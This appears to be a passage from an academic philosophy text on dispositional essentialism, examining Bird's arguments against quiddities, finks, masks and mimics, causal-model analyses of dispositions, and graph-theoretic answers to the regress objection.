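If charge could have had a different causal role, something other than its causal role must make it charge. Philosophers call this supposed intrinsic identity a quiddity. Bird argues that believers in quiddities have to accept some absurd possibilities. He adapts an argument by Roderick Chisholm about Adam and Noah. If neither man has any essential features that set him apart from the other, they could exchange their features one at a time, until Noah lives in Eden and Adam builds the ark. Similarly, if quiddities make properties what they are, charge and gravitational mass could have had each other's entire causal roles, in a world that would look exactly like ours.

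Bird finds both exchanges absurd. Noonan, in *Bird Against the Humeans*, sees no good reason to deny that either could happen. Chakravartty shares Bird's dislike of such exchanges but doubts that anything can resolve this clash of intuitions. The example shows what belief in quiddities involves, but it is unlikely to persuade anyone who already believes in them.

Bird's other argument is that if a property's identity doesn't depend on its causal role, we could never know whether our theoretical terms refer to anything. On that view, two properties in the same world could share a role. Suppose that two different properties both make bodies respond to forces in exactly the same way. Physicists use "inertial mass" as a name for the property that does this, so if there were two, the name would refer to neither. And if such a world is possible, then for all anyone knows it is the actual one.

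Noonan shows that this argument has a gap. Even if each of two properties could have had a role, it doesn't follow that both could have had it at once. In his example, Adam could have been wherever Noah was throughout Noah's life, but two men can't be in the same place all their lives. A believer in quiddities can accept that properties could swap roles and still hold that no two properties ever share a whole causal role in one world. A reason for this restriction would be welcome, but Bird's argument works only if the restriction is impossible, and he hasn't shown that.

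Swaps alone, however, raise a problem about knowledge, as Lewis argued in "Ramseyan Humility". Suppose physicists have completed their theory, and we replace each property name in it, such as "charge" or "mass", with "some property". The result is a long statement that there are properties that have certain relations to one another and to what we observe. This is the theory's Ramsey sentence, named after the philosopher Frank Ramsey. Every observation that supports the original theory supports the Ramsey sentence equally well. If other properties could have filled the same roles, the Ramsey sentence would have been true in that case too, so we could not learn from any observation which properties actually fill them.

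Lewis accepted this conclusion and kept the quiddities. Schaffer quotes him asking, "Who ever promised me that I was capable in principle of knowing everything?" The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Humility Regarding Intrinsic Properties* explains that, on one influential reading, we lack only knowledge of which property fills a role. Physicists could still know that some property makes electrons repel each other, and exactly how strongly. Lewis did think that the ignorance extends to almost all other properties, because the fundamental ones make them up, but only in a demanding sense of "know". *A partial defense of Ramseyan humility* argues that a similarly demanding sense of "identifying" a property is one legitimate sense among others.

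Bird finds even this consequence unacceptable. Schaffer, who believes in quiddities, thinks that nobody has to accept it. On his view, the argument is ordinary scepticism about the external world, applied to properties. A sceptic points out that a brain in a vat could have all the same experiences as a person with hands, and concludes that nobody knows they have hands. Most philosophers respond by trying to explain how people can know things despite such possibilities, not by claiming that brains in vats are impossible. Schaffer argues that the same explanations work for quiddities. If knowledge requires only a reliable method, for example, then physicists can know by reliable measurement that an electron has charge, even though they can't rule out a swap.

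Schaffer adds that rejecting quiddities doesn't remove the threat of scepticism. A sceptic can suggest that charge has never obeyed Coulomb's law and that all the evidence for the law comes from an enormous practical joke. Bird has to say that this is impossible, since charge couldn't fail to obey the law. But physicists can't tell just by thinking about charge that it obeys this law, so the sceptic can still ask how they know they haven't been fooled. The sceptic needs only a possibility that we can't rule out on our evidence, even if things couldn't really have been that way.

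In *Quiddistic Knowledge, Quiddistic Belief*, Schwarz argues that scepticism about quiddities differs in an important way from scepticism about ordinary scientific beliefs. Scientists believe that some neurons in the visual cortex respond to horizontal lines, and a sceptic doubts whether they are justified. According to Schwarz, we have no beliefs about quiddities for the sceptic to doubt. Nobody has an opinion about which of two swapped properties is the one in electrons. Schaffer could reply that people do believe electrons have charge, and that "charge" refers to whichever property actually fills the role. Whether this counts as a belief about the property's intrinsic nature depends on how much we require for knowing which property something is. Schwarz does seem right that nobody could learn from an ordinary answer to scepticism which quiddity was present, in the sense that interested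 Lewis.

The argument from ignorance doesn't refute quiddities, then, because it would need the further premise that a property's identity can't be hidden from us. Adding that premise would mean drawing a conclusion about individuation from a limit on identification, which was also the mistake in arguing that particles have only dispositions because physicists can detect nothing else. The argument does show a drawback of categoricalism. According to *The Essence of Dispositional Essentialism*, categoricalism makes the identity of a physical property across possible worlds independent of every feature by which we can detect it. It is reasonable to prefer a theory without such undetectable differences if it explains as much, but this is a preference for economy, not a proof.

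Someone can reject quiddities without accepting potencies. *What a Structuralist Theory of Properties Could Not Be* proposes that a physical property's identity includes its higher-order mathematical features, and so is neither merely causal nor wholly dispositional. On such a view, something that is neither a bare quiddity nor a response to a stimulus could distinguish charge from mass.

The argument against quiddities is also weaker above the fundamental level. Glass and quartz are both fragile, but the structures behind their fragility differ. Investigators can detect this difference because glass and quartz scatter X-rays differently, whereas no response would reveal a difference in quiddity. Someone can therefore reject quiddities and still say that two things with the same disposition belong to different kinds.

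### Shape and distance

Dispositional monism faces a regress objection because it makes properties depend on one another for their identity. It also has to account for shape and position, which seem categorical. Bird doesn't have to take a side in Mellor's dispute with Mumford about triangles, because his thesis covers only fundamental properties. The shape of a triangular gem is unlikely to be fundamental, since it depends on the distances between the gem's parts.

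But this only moves the problem to distance, which appears in many of the laws Bird wants to explain. The force between two charges depends on how far apart they are. Distance seems to be part of the stimulus here, much as Ryder held in criticising Mumford, and it seems to have no characteristic response of its own. If distance is fundamental and has no dispositional essence, dispositional monism is false.

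Bird looks to physics for an answer. In Newton's physics, space affects how bodies move but never changes in response to them. In general relativity, matter curves space-time and the curvature affects how matter moves. Bird (2005) therefore describes mass and space-time as a reciprocal pair of dispositions. An object's mass is its disposition to change the curvature of space-time, and each point of space-time is disposed to affect the motion of an object at that point. *Structural properties revisited* (Bird 2009) generalises this idea. If physical theories should be background-free, meaning that they should not include a fixed background like Newton's space, then the spatial separation between things can be a causally active relation. Bird concludes that we may understand it dispositionally.

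This is a good answer to the claim that space and distance are too inert to be dispositional. But it depends on how physics develops, because many successful quantum theories still use a fixed space-time. Having a causal role also doesn't imply having that role essentially. Armstrong could accept that the curvature of space-time affects the motion of planets, but only because of the laws, as he says of charge. To show that curvature is a potency, Bird would also need his other arguments, including the one against quiddities.

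If distance turns out to be categorical, Bird would have to give up monism, but he could keep dispositional essentialism and much of his account of laws. The derivation requires P, but not S, to have a dispositional essence. Charge could therefore be essentially a disposition to exert a force on other charges at various distances, even if distance itself were not a disposition.

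## Cases where a disposition and its test come apart

A grain of salt will not dissolve in brine that already holds as much salt as it can. Nobody would conclude that the grain is insoluble. But it is surprisingly hard to say what solubility is in a way that allows for cases like this. The obvious attempt is the simple conditional analysis, which Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, says that all of us used to believe:

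x is disposed to give manifestation M under stimulus S if and only if x would give M if S occurred.

The words "if and only if" join two claims. The first, which Bird's derivation of laws relies on, is that anything with the disposition would give M if S occurred. The second is that anything that would give M if S occurred has the disposition. There are counterexamples to both.

### Finks, masks and mimics

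C. B. Martin's counterexample uses an imaginary device, the electro-fink. A wire is live if it is disposed to pass current to a conductor that touches it. Suppose a generator feeds a wire, but an electro-fink cuts the connection the moment a conductor touches the wire. The untouched wire is live, yet no current would flow if a conductor touched it, so it is false that a live wire would always pass current if touched. The electro-fink can also work in reverse, connecting a dead wire to the generator the moment a conductor touches the wire. Current would then flow on contact although the untouched wire is dead, so the converse claim, that a wire is live if it would pass current when touched, is also false.

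A fink doesn't have to act instantly if the manifestation takes time. Lewis makes this point in reply to the objection that any real device would let some current through before it reacted. The manifestation could be, for example, enough current for long enough to electrocute someone. A fast circuit breaker can stop that process partway, so an ordinary device can be a fink.

Another objection is that the wire has only a more complicated disposition, which includes a tendency to go dead. Lewis replies with a case in which the fink is entirely outside the object. A sorcerer likes one glass from a production line and plans to cast a spell that toughens it if anything strikes it. Until then he leaves the glass alone, so it has the same inner nature as the other glasses. Lewis concludes that it is fragile because they are. He assumes that two things with the same inner nature, under the same laws,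 have the same dispositions. The example of the door key and the changed lock suggests that this isn't true of every disposition, but it is plausible for fragility, and Lewis needs only one counterexample.

A fink adds or removes a disposition, whereas a mask leaves the disposition in place and blocks its manifestation. Bird calls masks "antidotes", after his main example. Suppose someone takes an antidote that protects the body without changing the poison, then swallows a normally fatal dose of the poison. The poison is still disposed to kill people who swallow it, but this person survives. Like the live wire, this is a counterexample to the claim that anything with a disposition would produce the corresponding response if tested.

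Masks and finks can be hard to tell apart. Bird (2004), in *Antidotes all the way down?*, describes an irascible man who thinks anger is a sin. If he takes a fast-acting drug at the first provocation and becomes placid, the drug is a fink. If he instead restrains himself, he is still irascible and has only masked the disposition.

In a mimic case, something produces the manifestation in an object that lacks the disposition. Schlosser's *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised* describes an iron cooking pot attached to a grenade that any blow would set off. The pot would break if struck, but iron pots aren't fragile, so an object that would break if struck isn't necessarily fragile. The grenade differs from a fink because it doesn't make the iron fragile before blowing it apart.

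Lewis gives a similar case, which he credits to Daniel Nolan. Styrofoam dishes make a distinctive sound when struck, and a man who hates styrofoam tears them apart whenever he hears it. Lewis accepts that a dish near this man is disposed to end up broken if struck. He leaves open whether this makes the dish fragile, since fragile things usually break by a more direct process. But not every disposition requires a direct process. People call HIV a lethal virus even though it disables the body's defences and other infections then kill the patient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the question of what it is to be disposed to give M under S from the question of which S and M belong to a word like "fragile". Some disputes about mimics are really about what such words mean.

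### Lewis's repair

Lewis noticed that finks work by changing an object's causal basis, such as the structure of bonds in a glass. Slightly simplified, his reformed analysis is that an object x is disposed at a time to give response M to stimulus S if and only if x then has some intrinsic property B such that, if S occurred and x kept B for long enough, S and B would together cause x to give M. An intrinsic property is one that a thing has in itself, whatever its surroundings.

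The sorcerer's glass has the right bonds. His spell would remove them, but a blow would break the glass if it kept them, so the analysis correctly counts it as fragile. Suppose the sorcerer would also make a tough plastic cup brittle if anything struck it. The cup would break, but before the blow it has no property that could serve as B, so it is not fragile.

Lewis also requires B to be all that the object contributes to the cause. Otherwise a fink could supply a missing part. If breaking requires two properties and a glass has only one, the glass isn't yet fragile, even if a blow would instantly give it the other. The analysis must also be selective about what it holds fixed, because a glass whose entire inner state never changed couldn't bend or crack, so no blow could break it.

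Masks defeat the reformed analysis because they leave B intact. When someone swallows a poison with its antidote, the poison keeps its chemical structure throughout, but the person survives. Lewis suggests that we have merely described the stimulus badly, and that a poison is something that kills people who swallow it without its antidote. He suspects that this description and talk of masks may be only different ways of presenting the same facts.

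Bird argues that, because different poisons have different antidotes, the stimulus for being poisonous in general would have to be swallowing or injection in the absence of every antidote to any poison. Suppose a woman takes dimercaprol, which works against arsenic, and a cobra then bites her. Dimercaprol doesn't work against the venom, and she dies because the venom is poisonous. But the revised stimulus never occurred, since she had taken an antidote to some poison. The revised disposition therefore can't explain her death, although the original one can. We could define a separate disposition for each type of poison, but there might still be too many antidotes to list, and to find them we would need to know how the poison works, even though people can recognise a poison without knowing that.

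Schlosser tries to keep Lewis's approach without such a list. On this proposal, we ask what would happen if stimulus, basis and manifestation depended on one another only through the basis and stimulus interacting to produce the manifestation. A glass then counts as fragile even if the sorcerer would wrap it in a protective coating when it was struck, because we set aside the further connection that the coating belongs to. To exclude the pot with the grenade, Schlosser adds that the interaction must produce the manifestation directly. This seems right for the pot but questionable for HIV, which kills only through other infections. How direct the process must be probably varies from one disposition to another.

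### Ideal conditions

In Ryder's account of Mumford's 1998 book, calling a vase fragile implies that, under ideal conditions, it breaks if something strikes it. Mumford doesn't try to list the things that can interfere. The context determines which conditions are ideal. They are usually the ordinary ones, but for an astrophysicist they might be those at the centre of a star. When a vase survives a hard blow, people look for an explanation, such as packing material inside it, which suggests that they were already assuming certain conditions.

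One objection to Mumford's conditional is that "ideal" means only "whatever lets the disposition show". The conditional would then mean that the vase would break unless something stopped it from breaking, which is true of almost anything. Ryder notes that it is true even of a triangular object that it would break if something struck it and nothing prevented it from breaking. Martin had already argued that finks and other interferers have nothing in common except that they stop the manifestation, so there is no independent way to describe what a saving clause excludes. Handfield, in *Unfinkable dispositions*, defines ideal conditions as the actual laws of nature together with the absence of any external finks or masks. He admits that this is circular as an analysis but thinks it still helps to distinguish dispositional properties from categorical ones.

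Mumford's own version has more content than this, because ordinary conditions need not be favourable ones. But for the same reason it can give doubtful results. Ryder imagines that all the substances we call poisons are beneficial, and kill only in combination with an unnoticed ingredient of our drinking water. Since drinking the water is ordinary, the substances count as poisonous on Mumford's account. Ryder thinks that if we learned about the ingredient, we would stop calling them poisonous, or at least hesitate to. That isn't obvious, since a doctor would still have good reason to warn people about them, although a warning that mentioned the water would be better.

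Masks inside the bearer are another difficulty. Ryder's example is a neuron that is disposed to fire when glutamate reaches it, but contains a channel blocker that stops it. If ideal conditions concern only the neuron's surroundings, it won't fire even when they are ideal. Handfield would say that the neuron has lost the disposition, because he holds that nothing intrinsic to an object can fink or mask its dispositions. On his view, a glass with a built-in protective spell is just a strange kind of tough glass. Ryder thinks the answer depends partly on our interests, including how easily the block can be removed and whether we are treating the cell as simple or complex. So investigators may have to decide what belongs to the bearer and what belongs to the background before they can say whether a disposition is present.

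Ryder's own proposal drops ideal conditions. Ascribing a disposition to something then implies only that the laws of nature allow the manifestation to follow the stimulus in some circumstances. This distinguishes fragile things from indestructible ones but, as Ryder concedes, not from fairly durable ones, which also break in some circumstances. To say whether a thing is fragile or fairly durable, we have to say something about the circumstances.

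### Interference at the fundamental level

Bird's theory would face fewer problems if nothing could interfere with fundamental dispositions, and he argues that finks, at least, cannot. A fink has to remove the disposition after the stimulus and before the manifestation, so there must be a delay during which the manifestation still depends on the disposition. A struck glass has such a delay because cracks take time to spread. But a fundamental property has no underlying structure in which anything could develop. Its state halfway through the supposed delay would be the same as its state at the end, and Bird sees no reason why the manifestation should follow one and not the other. He concludes that the manifestation follows the stimulus immediately or, if time is discrete, at the next moment, which leaves a fink no time to act.

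Handfield doubts this, and physics gives some reason to agree. A muon decays after about two millionths of a second on average, and physicists know of no inner process that times the decay. This makes a delay without such a process seem less mysterious, though it isn't a direct counterexample, because decay may not be a response to any stimulus.

Masks are harder to exclude, as Bird acknowledges, because a mask can be in place long before the stimulus. He suggests we could include the absence of masks in the stimulus. The objections to doing this for poisons mostly don't apply to a fundamental property, which has no variety of underlying structures and no deeper mechanism to disrupt. Any mechanism at the fundamental level might break down into steps that have no masks. In a row of a hundred dominoes, for example, removing the twenty-ninth stops the first from bringing down the last, but doesn't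 mask the first's disposition to knock over the second. Bird thinks the prospects for excluding masks at the fundamental level are good, and leaves the question to physics.

Schrenk, in *Antidotes for Dispositional Essentialism*, argues that dispositionalists can't consistently hold two claims that Bird has made. In 1998 Bird wrote that "a causal chain can always be interfered with", and used this against Lewis. In *Nature's Metaphysics* he wrote that, necessarily, a potency that receives its stimulus will manifest. If interference shows that a poison might not kill, it shows even more clearly that the poison doesn't kill of necessity.

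Schrenk also suggests that dispositionalists can reply by adding "if nothing interferes" to the necessary conditional. This would be circular in a definition meant to eliminate talk of dispositions, but Bird isn't trying to eliminate such talk. Schrenk compares the result to Carnap's rule for "soluble", which also gives only part of the word's meaning. Mellor also uses rules like Carnap's to answer the objections to simple conditionals.

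However, for the manifestation to follow in every possible world, the clause this reply adds must exclude merely possible interferers as well as actual ones. It must therefore cover everything that could reach the object in time to make a difference, so the necessary connection is between a whole state of the surroundings and a later one. Schrenk contrasts this with "necessarily, electrons are negatively charged", which remains true whatever else we suppose about the electron. Strictly speaking, Bird's amended conditional also remains true whatever we add, because adding a mask to conditions that exclude masks describes something impossible. But the potency and its stimulus no longer guarantee the manifestation by themselves. The clause for charge might be short enough to write down if physics has only a few basic forces, but the clause for a poison is too long.

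### Holding other things fixed

Experimenters rarely have a complete list of what could interfere with a test. They hold some influences fixed, change another, and see whether the result changes. Two recent analyses of dispositions use causal models to make this method precise.

Friend (2023), in *Structural Equations and Analysis of Dispositions*, uses equations that give the value of an effect in terms of the values of its causes. Such an equation also tells us what would happen if someone intervened and set one of the causes to a new value. In Friend's main example, B is 1 if an object is buoyant, L is 1 if someone puts it in a liquid, W is 1 if a weight holds it down, and R is 1 if it rises. Otherwise each is 0. The equation is:

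R = B × L × (1 − W)

Suppose we test a cork, for which B is 1, and a stone, for which B is 0. The equation gives these values of R:

| | No weight, out of water | No weight, in water | Weight, out of water | Weight, in water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cork | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Stone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With weights attached, the cork and the stone give the same results. If we remove the weights (W = 0), putting the cork in water changes R from 0 to 1, while R stays at 0 for the stone. The cork's equation then reduces to R = L. At this stage, Friend proposes that an object is buoyant if we can get R = L from its true equation by setting the other variables to suitable values. This is true of the cork even while a weight holds it down.

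The same method works for a fink. Suppose an object would corrode and lose its buoyancy on contact with water, so that B = 1 − L. In water B is 0 and the object doesn't rise. But if we hold B at 1, we get R = L again. This is similar to Lewis's analysis, in which we consider what would happen if the glass kept its bonds.

We should also check what happens without the stimulus. A stone that a fishing line is pulling upwards would rise in water, so the simple conditional analysis wrongly counts it as buoyant. But the stone also rises in air, so its rising doesn't depend on the water.

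Mimics require a further condition. Imagine a stone whose underside reacts so violently with water that the reaction drives it upwards, so that it rises only in water. While the reaction continues, R = L holds for the stone just as it does for the cork, though the stone would no longer rise if an experimenter blocked the reaction. Friend therefore adds that the dependence must be due to the right process, which for buoyancy involves the force of the liquid on the object. Investigators have to discover part of what this process is. Friend also allows one disposition to work through somewhat different processes, as when fragile things have different kinds of chemical bond. This is reasonable, but it leaves open how different two processes can be before they belong to different dispositions.

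Friend's approach also has an advantage over a pass-or-fail test because it can detect a disposition despite interference. A cork held down by a weight still pulls on the string, so someone can detect its buoyancy by measuring the tension, without removing the weight. This is useful because many dispositions are never observed without interference. For example, every real spring has some damping, so nobody observes exactly the behaviour that its stiffness alone would produce.

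*A causal Bayes net analysis of dispositions* (Gebharter and Fischer, 2019) uses probabilities instead. A causal Bayes net is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, with probabilities for the variables. Its main assumption is that once a variable's direct causes are known, only its effects carry further information about it. On this analysis, things of a certain type have a disposition if there is some background in which bringing about the stimulus makes the manifestation more likely. The experimenter must set this background by intervention, because things that merely happen to share it might also be alike in other ways.

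Suppose a machine puts corks in water half the time and, independently, attaches weights to 80 per cent of them. Then 10 per cent of the corks rise, since 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. If we put every cork in water, 20 per cent rise. If we first remove all the weights, putting every cork in water increases the share that rise from 50 to 100 per cent. If we first attach a weight to every cork, none rises in either case. The corks are equally buoyant throughout, but putting them all in water increases the share that rise by 10 percentage points, by 50 points or not at all, depending on the background. Gebharter and Fischer require an increase in at least one background, so the corks count as disposed to rise in water.

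Gebharter and Fischer accept some odd consequences of this generous requirement. On their account, the dead wire with the electro-fink was conductive all along, and finks are a kind of mask. A deep-frozen rubber ball is still elastic, but the cold masks its elasticity. Styrofoam is fragile because striking it makes it likely to break when the styrofoam-hater is present. But by the same reasoning, iron pots would be fragile, because a blow would break one that had a grenade attached. If any background will do, almost everything has almost every disposition, so saying that a thing has one tells us very little. Naming the background is more informative, as in saying that an iron pot would break under a light blow with a grenade attached but not without one.

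These cases affect how dispositions can individuate things, because a single test result never settles which disposition is present. An object that stays at the bottom of a tank might be a stone, a cork with a weight attached, or something that lost its buoyancy on contact with the water. An object that rises might be a cork, or a stone whose underside reacts with the water. Results from a neural network are ambiguous in the same way when other parts compensate for a change. A single result can still be good evidence if such interference is unlikely.

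So if responses are to determine what kind of thing something is, the account of the kind has to specify the background conditions, for example that an uncoated grain dissolves in fresh water at room temperature. Investigators must be able to check these conditions without first looking at the response. Otherwise they could explain away any failed test by saying that conditions weren't ideal, and no claim about the kind could turn out to be wrong. The list of conditions will probably be incomplete, and someone who discovers a new mask may have to add to it. But a new background doesn't automatically mean a new disposition. In Friend's equation, the cork has the same value of B with or without the weight, and that value, together with L and W, accounts for its behaviour in both cases.

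## The regress objection and the answer from graph theory

We can explain a cork's buoyancy in terms of rising, which we already understand. If Bird's dispositional monism is true, we can't explain fundamental properties this way, because each is a disposition to respond to a stimulus, and both the stimulus and the response involve further properties of the same sort. Suppose charge is the disposition to experience a force in an electric field. To say what charge is, we have to mention force and field strength. But field strength seems to be a disposition to exert forces on charged things, which brings us back to charge.

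E. J. Lowe objected in 2006 that on this view the identity of a property is never settled. Each property gets its identity from a second one, the second from a third, and the chain either goes on forever or forms a circle. In a later passage that Azzano quotes, Lowe compares such properties to two people who try to make a living by taking in each other's washing. In Bird's own comparison, if every word got its meaning from an explicit definition, the definitions would have to go in a circle, and no word would mean anything.

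Sider, in *Bird on the Regress Argument*, puts the objection into premises, which in slightly adapted form are these:

1. If dispositional monism is true, every property has some other property in its essence.
2. If every property does, then either there are infinitely many properties or there is a cycle, in which P₁ has P₂ in its essence, P₂ has P₃, and so on back to P₁.
3. There are not infinitely many properties.
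4. There are no such cycles.
5. Therefore dispositional monism is false.

Premise 2 holds because a chain through finitely many properties must eventually return to one it has already passed. A monist who accepts premise 3 therefore has to accept a cycle and explain why it is harmless.

Richard Swinburne's version of the objection concerns knowledge. If we know a disposition only by knowing its manifestation, and each manifestation is another disposition, then knowing one disposition always requires knowing another. Bird replies that the chain can end in a mental state. If a property reliably causes a certain mental state, a person can know about the property just by being in that state, without knowing anything about the state. Ingthorsson objects in *The Regress of Pure Powers Revisited* (2015) that the state would then be about its cause, whereas a pure disposition has no nature beyond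 what it can bring about. Bird's reply also doesn't answer Lowe's objection, since a property needs an identity whether or not anyone knows about it.

### Points and arrows

Bird's answer to Lowe, which Coates calls the standard response, uses graph theory, the mathematics of points joined by lines. Each point represents a property, and an arrow runs from each property to its manifestation. Bird adapts the idea from Randall Dipert, who proposed that the whole concrete world is a graph. The pattern as a whole is meant to settle every property's identity at once, so nobody has to follow a chain from one property to the next.

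Whether this works depends on the symmetry of the pattern. A pattern is symmetric if some of its points can be moved into one another's places while preserving all the arrows. Mathematicians call such a rearrangement a non-trivial automorphism. Bird requires a pattern that has none.

We can leave stimuli out for the moment and take three properties that form a ring:

A→B, B→C, C→A

If A takes B's place, B takes C's and C takes A's, then the arrow A→B becomes B→C, B→C becomes C→A, and C→A becomes A→B. These are the same three arrows, so the properties' places don't distinguish them.

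Now redirect C's arrow to get a lopsided pattern:

A→B, B→C, C→B

A receives no arrows, B receives two and C receives one. Any reshuffling that preserves the arrows also preserves these numbers, so it leaves every point where it is. We can also pick out A without naming the others, as the property x such that, for some y and z, there are arrows from x to y, from y to z and from z to y, but none from y to x.

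Busse (2021) proves in *Asymmetry cannot solve the circularity/regress problem of property structuralism* that this is possible for every point in an asymmetric pattern, provided that the description lists the missing arrows as well as the present ones. Without the last clause, B would also fit the description of A, with C as y and B itself as z. Azzano gives a similar formula for a pattern of four properties but leaves out the clauses about missing arrows, so all four properties satisfy it. Adding those clauses fixes the formula.

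The lopsided pattern has a more serious difficulty, which is that B and C differ only in the arrows they receive. Each is a disposition to produce the other, and if a property is what it does, it is hard to see why it should matter what else produces it. Tugby (2013), in *Graph-Theoretic Models of Dispositional Structures*, reports that Bird's test is stricter and considers only what we reach by following the arrows away from each point. B and C fail that test, at least if we leave out stimuli.

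### Partners instead of stimuli

Bird's full graphs have a second kind of arrow, which runs from each property to its stimulus. For a charged particle in an electric field, one arrow would run from charge to its manifestation, acceleration, and another from charge to the field property that acts as its stimulus. That property has its own manifestation, which in Bird's graphs is generally different from that of charge.

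Tugby argues that this misdescribes what happens. The field is disposed to set charged particles moving, and it is hard to think of any way this disposition manifests except in the acceleration. The particle starts to accelerate as soon as it is in the field, which leaves no time for a separate stimulating event. Like Mumford in his later work, Tugby follows Martin in treating the two properties as partners, partly to avoid a regress of stimuli. His graphs therefore have an arrow from each partner to the manifestation they share, and no stimulus arrows.

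At first this makes asymmetry harder to achieve, because two partners with a common manifestation and no other connections have matching places in the graph. If partners always came in pairs, there would also be an even number of arrows. Bird requires each fundamental property to have exactly one manifestation, which would then be impossible in a world with an odd number of fundamental properties. Tugby solves this by allowing larger groups, such as the match, the rough surface and the oxygen that together produce a flame. He also allows dispositions that manifest without any partner, as a particle's disposition to decay radioactively seems to do.

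The lopsided pattern now looks better. Tugby constructs a world with three fundamental properties, in which A and C jointly produce B, and B spontaneously produces C. B and C differ in what they do, because B acts alone and C needs A. Nothing produces A, but this may not be a problem. Tugby suggests that conserved quantities such as charge are like this, since no process creates new amounts of them. So his criticism changes which graphs a dispositionalist should draw, but it leaves Bird's strategy intact and arguably improves it.

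### Is the answer itself circular?

A pattern of properties is made of properties, so it may seem unable to settle which properties they are. Yates asks which came first, the powers or the structure. Azzano replies that one fact, such as the fact that a certain property is A, is explained by another. In the lopsided pattern, the explaining fact is that this property has an arrow to something that sends none back but exchanges arrows with something or other. This fact doesn't mention B or C by name, so we can say which property is A without first settling which is B. I think Azzano's reply removes the circle that Lowe complained of, as long as the question is only which property is which.

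The graph-theoretic answer has one gap, which Azzano acknowledges. Suppose there could be three further properties with the arrows D→E, E→F and F→E. A and D would then have the same place in two matching patterns, so one description would fit both. Azzano would reject such duplicates because no investigation could detect the difference between them and positing them serves no useful purpose. This is sensible, but it is the same preference for economy that counted in favour of Bird's rejection of quiddities, and graph theory adds nothing to it. According to Azzano, Stephen Barker, who examined Bird's monism in *Dispositional monism, relational constitution and quiddities* (2009), was satisfied with this strategy.

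David Oderberg thought that a world with this structure would be absurdly easy to destroy. Suppose a property exists only while something has it, and everything that has A disappears. Only B→C and C→B remain, and because that pattern is symmetric, B and C lose their identities. On Oderberg's argument, the whole world then ceases to exist. Shackel (2011), in *The world as a graph*, answers that a property can exist as long as something has it at some time, as Armstrong held. A would then keep its place in the pattern even after everything that had it was gone. Shackel concedes that Bird's view probably can't be combined with the claims that only the present exists and that properties exist only in the things that have them.

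Oderberg also argued that if properties exist whether or not anything has them, a single property that nothing had could stop all change. If nothing had B, then A and C couldn't manifest, nor could anything whose manifestation was A or C, and so on. Shackel replies that dispositions often produce properties that nothing had before. An electron that drops to a lower energy level would emit a photon even if there had been no photons a moment earlier. Oderberg (2012), in *Graph structuralism and its discontents*, maintains that Shackel has deflected none of his concerns, but the photon seems a good counterexample to the claim that all change would stop.

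One of Shackel's results is less favourable to Bird. If each property has exactly one manifestation, every finite connected pattern that meets Bird's requirements is what Shackel calls a snowflake, a ring of arrows that may have branches leading into it. In the lopsided pattern, B and C form the ring and A is the branch. So asymmetry never removes the cycle that premise 4 prohibits, but at most makes it harmless.

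### Three properties, but what are they?

Suppose Ann phones Bob, and Bob and Cara phone each other. "The one nobody phones" picks out Ann. But the pattern of calls would be the same if the three were banks or answering machines, so it doesn't show what Ann is. Similarly, the lopsided pattern shows that there are three properties and gives each its own place, but it doesn't seem to show what any of them is.

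Ingthorsson calls the corresponding problem for dispositions the nature regress. If the whole nature of J is to be a disposition for K, then J's nature depends on K's, which depends on the nature of K's manifestation L, and so on. No step supplies a nature for the earlier ones to depend on, or as Ingthorsson puts it, "everything wants a nature but nothing provides a nature". He thinks the answer from graph theory doesn't answer Lowe's question about what a property is in itself, because a unique place in a web only makes a property numerically distinct from the others.

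Bird has complained that critics who raise objections of this kind assume what they set out to prove, that a disposition needs support from something else. Ingthorsson replies that the critics take this assumption from Bird, who says that the essence of a property is a relation to other properties, and that they only ask what follows if every property is like that. Ingthorsson also sees a tension between Bird's claims that an electron has its charge by itself, even if it never meets another charge, and that the whole essence of charge is a relation. Bird holds that manifestations that never occur still exist as possibilities, so charge always has something to be related to, but those possible manifestations would need natures too.

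Busse argues that the pattern doesn't even explain why the properties are distinct. In the lopsided pattern there is an arrow from A to B and none from A to C, so by elementary logic B is not C. Bird says that identity and distinctness supervene on the relations, which means that they can't differ unless the relations do. Busse accepts this but points out that it doesn't establish what depends on what. We could equally say that there must already be three things for the pattern to hold among. Mass and volume fix density in this sense, but density and volume also fix mass, and they can't each make the others what they are. Sider similarly asks why Bird starts with the essences of properties and then defends a claim about what can vary with what.

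Busse also doubts that asymmetry is needed. Tugby holds that two properties with all the same relations would be one property, so a symmetric pattern would contain fewer properties than it appears to. But in the ring, A has an arrow to B and none to itself, so A can't be B. The same reasoning separates B from C and C from A, so the ring contains three properties even though nothing distinguishes their places. Busse compares them to the two square roots of −1, which play exactly the same role in algebra and are still two numbers.

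He also adapts a case from John Hawthorne in which a property P gives one response if exactly one of S₁ and S₂ is present, and a different response if both are. S₁ and S₂ could be alike in every other respect. If we counted them as one property, we could not distinguish the presence of one from the presence of both, although the difference affects what happens. This is a strong argument against the collapse, so a monist needs some other reason to rule out symmetric worlds.

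Busse thinks the deeper problem is that an essence has to be built out of something. For example, the essence of the set {Socrates} is to have Socrates as its only member, and this works because Socrates doesn't depend on the set. If we try to build A in the same way, as the property with an arrow to B, we need B first, but B needs C and C needs B. Replacing "an arrow to B" with "an arrow to something" doesn't help, because there must be things for "something" to range over.

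A monist could say that a web of relations comes first and that all the properties arise from it together. Similarly, a storyteller creates a king and his daughter together by saying that there was once a king who had a daughter. Busse thinks it is unclear how such a web could exist without things for it to relate. Even if it could, the properties would depend on something more basic, as the characters depend on the story, whereas Bird took them to be fundamental.

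We would also still need to show that these properties do anything. The king in the story has a daughter only according to the story, since a fictional character can't literally have children. Barker made a similar point in work after his 2009 article. According to Busse, he argued that even if relations between properties constitute charge, this doesn't explain why charged particles accelerate. Tugby compares Bird's arrows with Armstrong's relation of necessitation and accepts that they may face similar objections. If so, Bird's laws have the weakness that Bird found in Armstrong's.

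### How far the objection reaches

A monist can answer that an arrow means one property is a disposition to produce another, so the web shows what each property does, and to ask for more is to ask for a quiddity. This is a good reply to a critic who thinks that every property needs a hidden inner character, but Ingthorsson's objection requires only that something in the web have a nature that doesn't derive from other properties. In the lopsided pattern, we learn from the web only that B produces something which, together with a third property, produces B. A graph of real physics would have many more arrows, but they would all give the same kind of information.

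The monist could also accept the circle. Barnes (2018), in *Symmetric Dependence*, argues that two things can depend on each other, contrary to the usual view among metaphysicians. If Barnes is right, premise 4 is no longer obvious. Busse replies that alleged cases of mutual dependence are hard to describe except by repeating that the things depend on each other. Busse's reply seems to apply here, because allowing essences to form a circle does not yet explain what they are.

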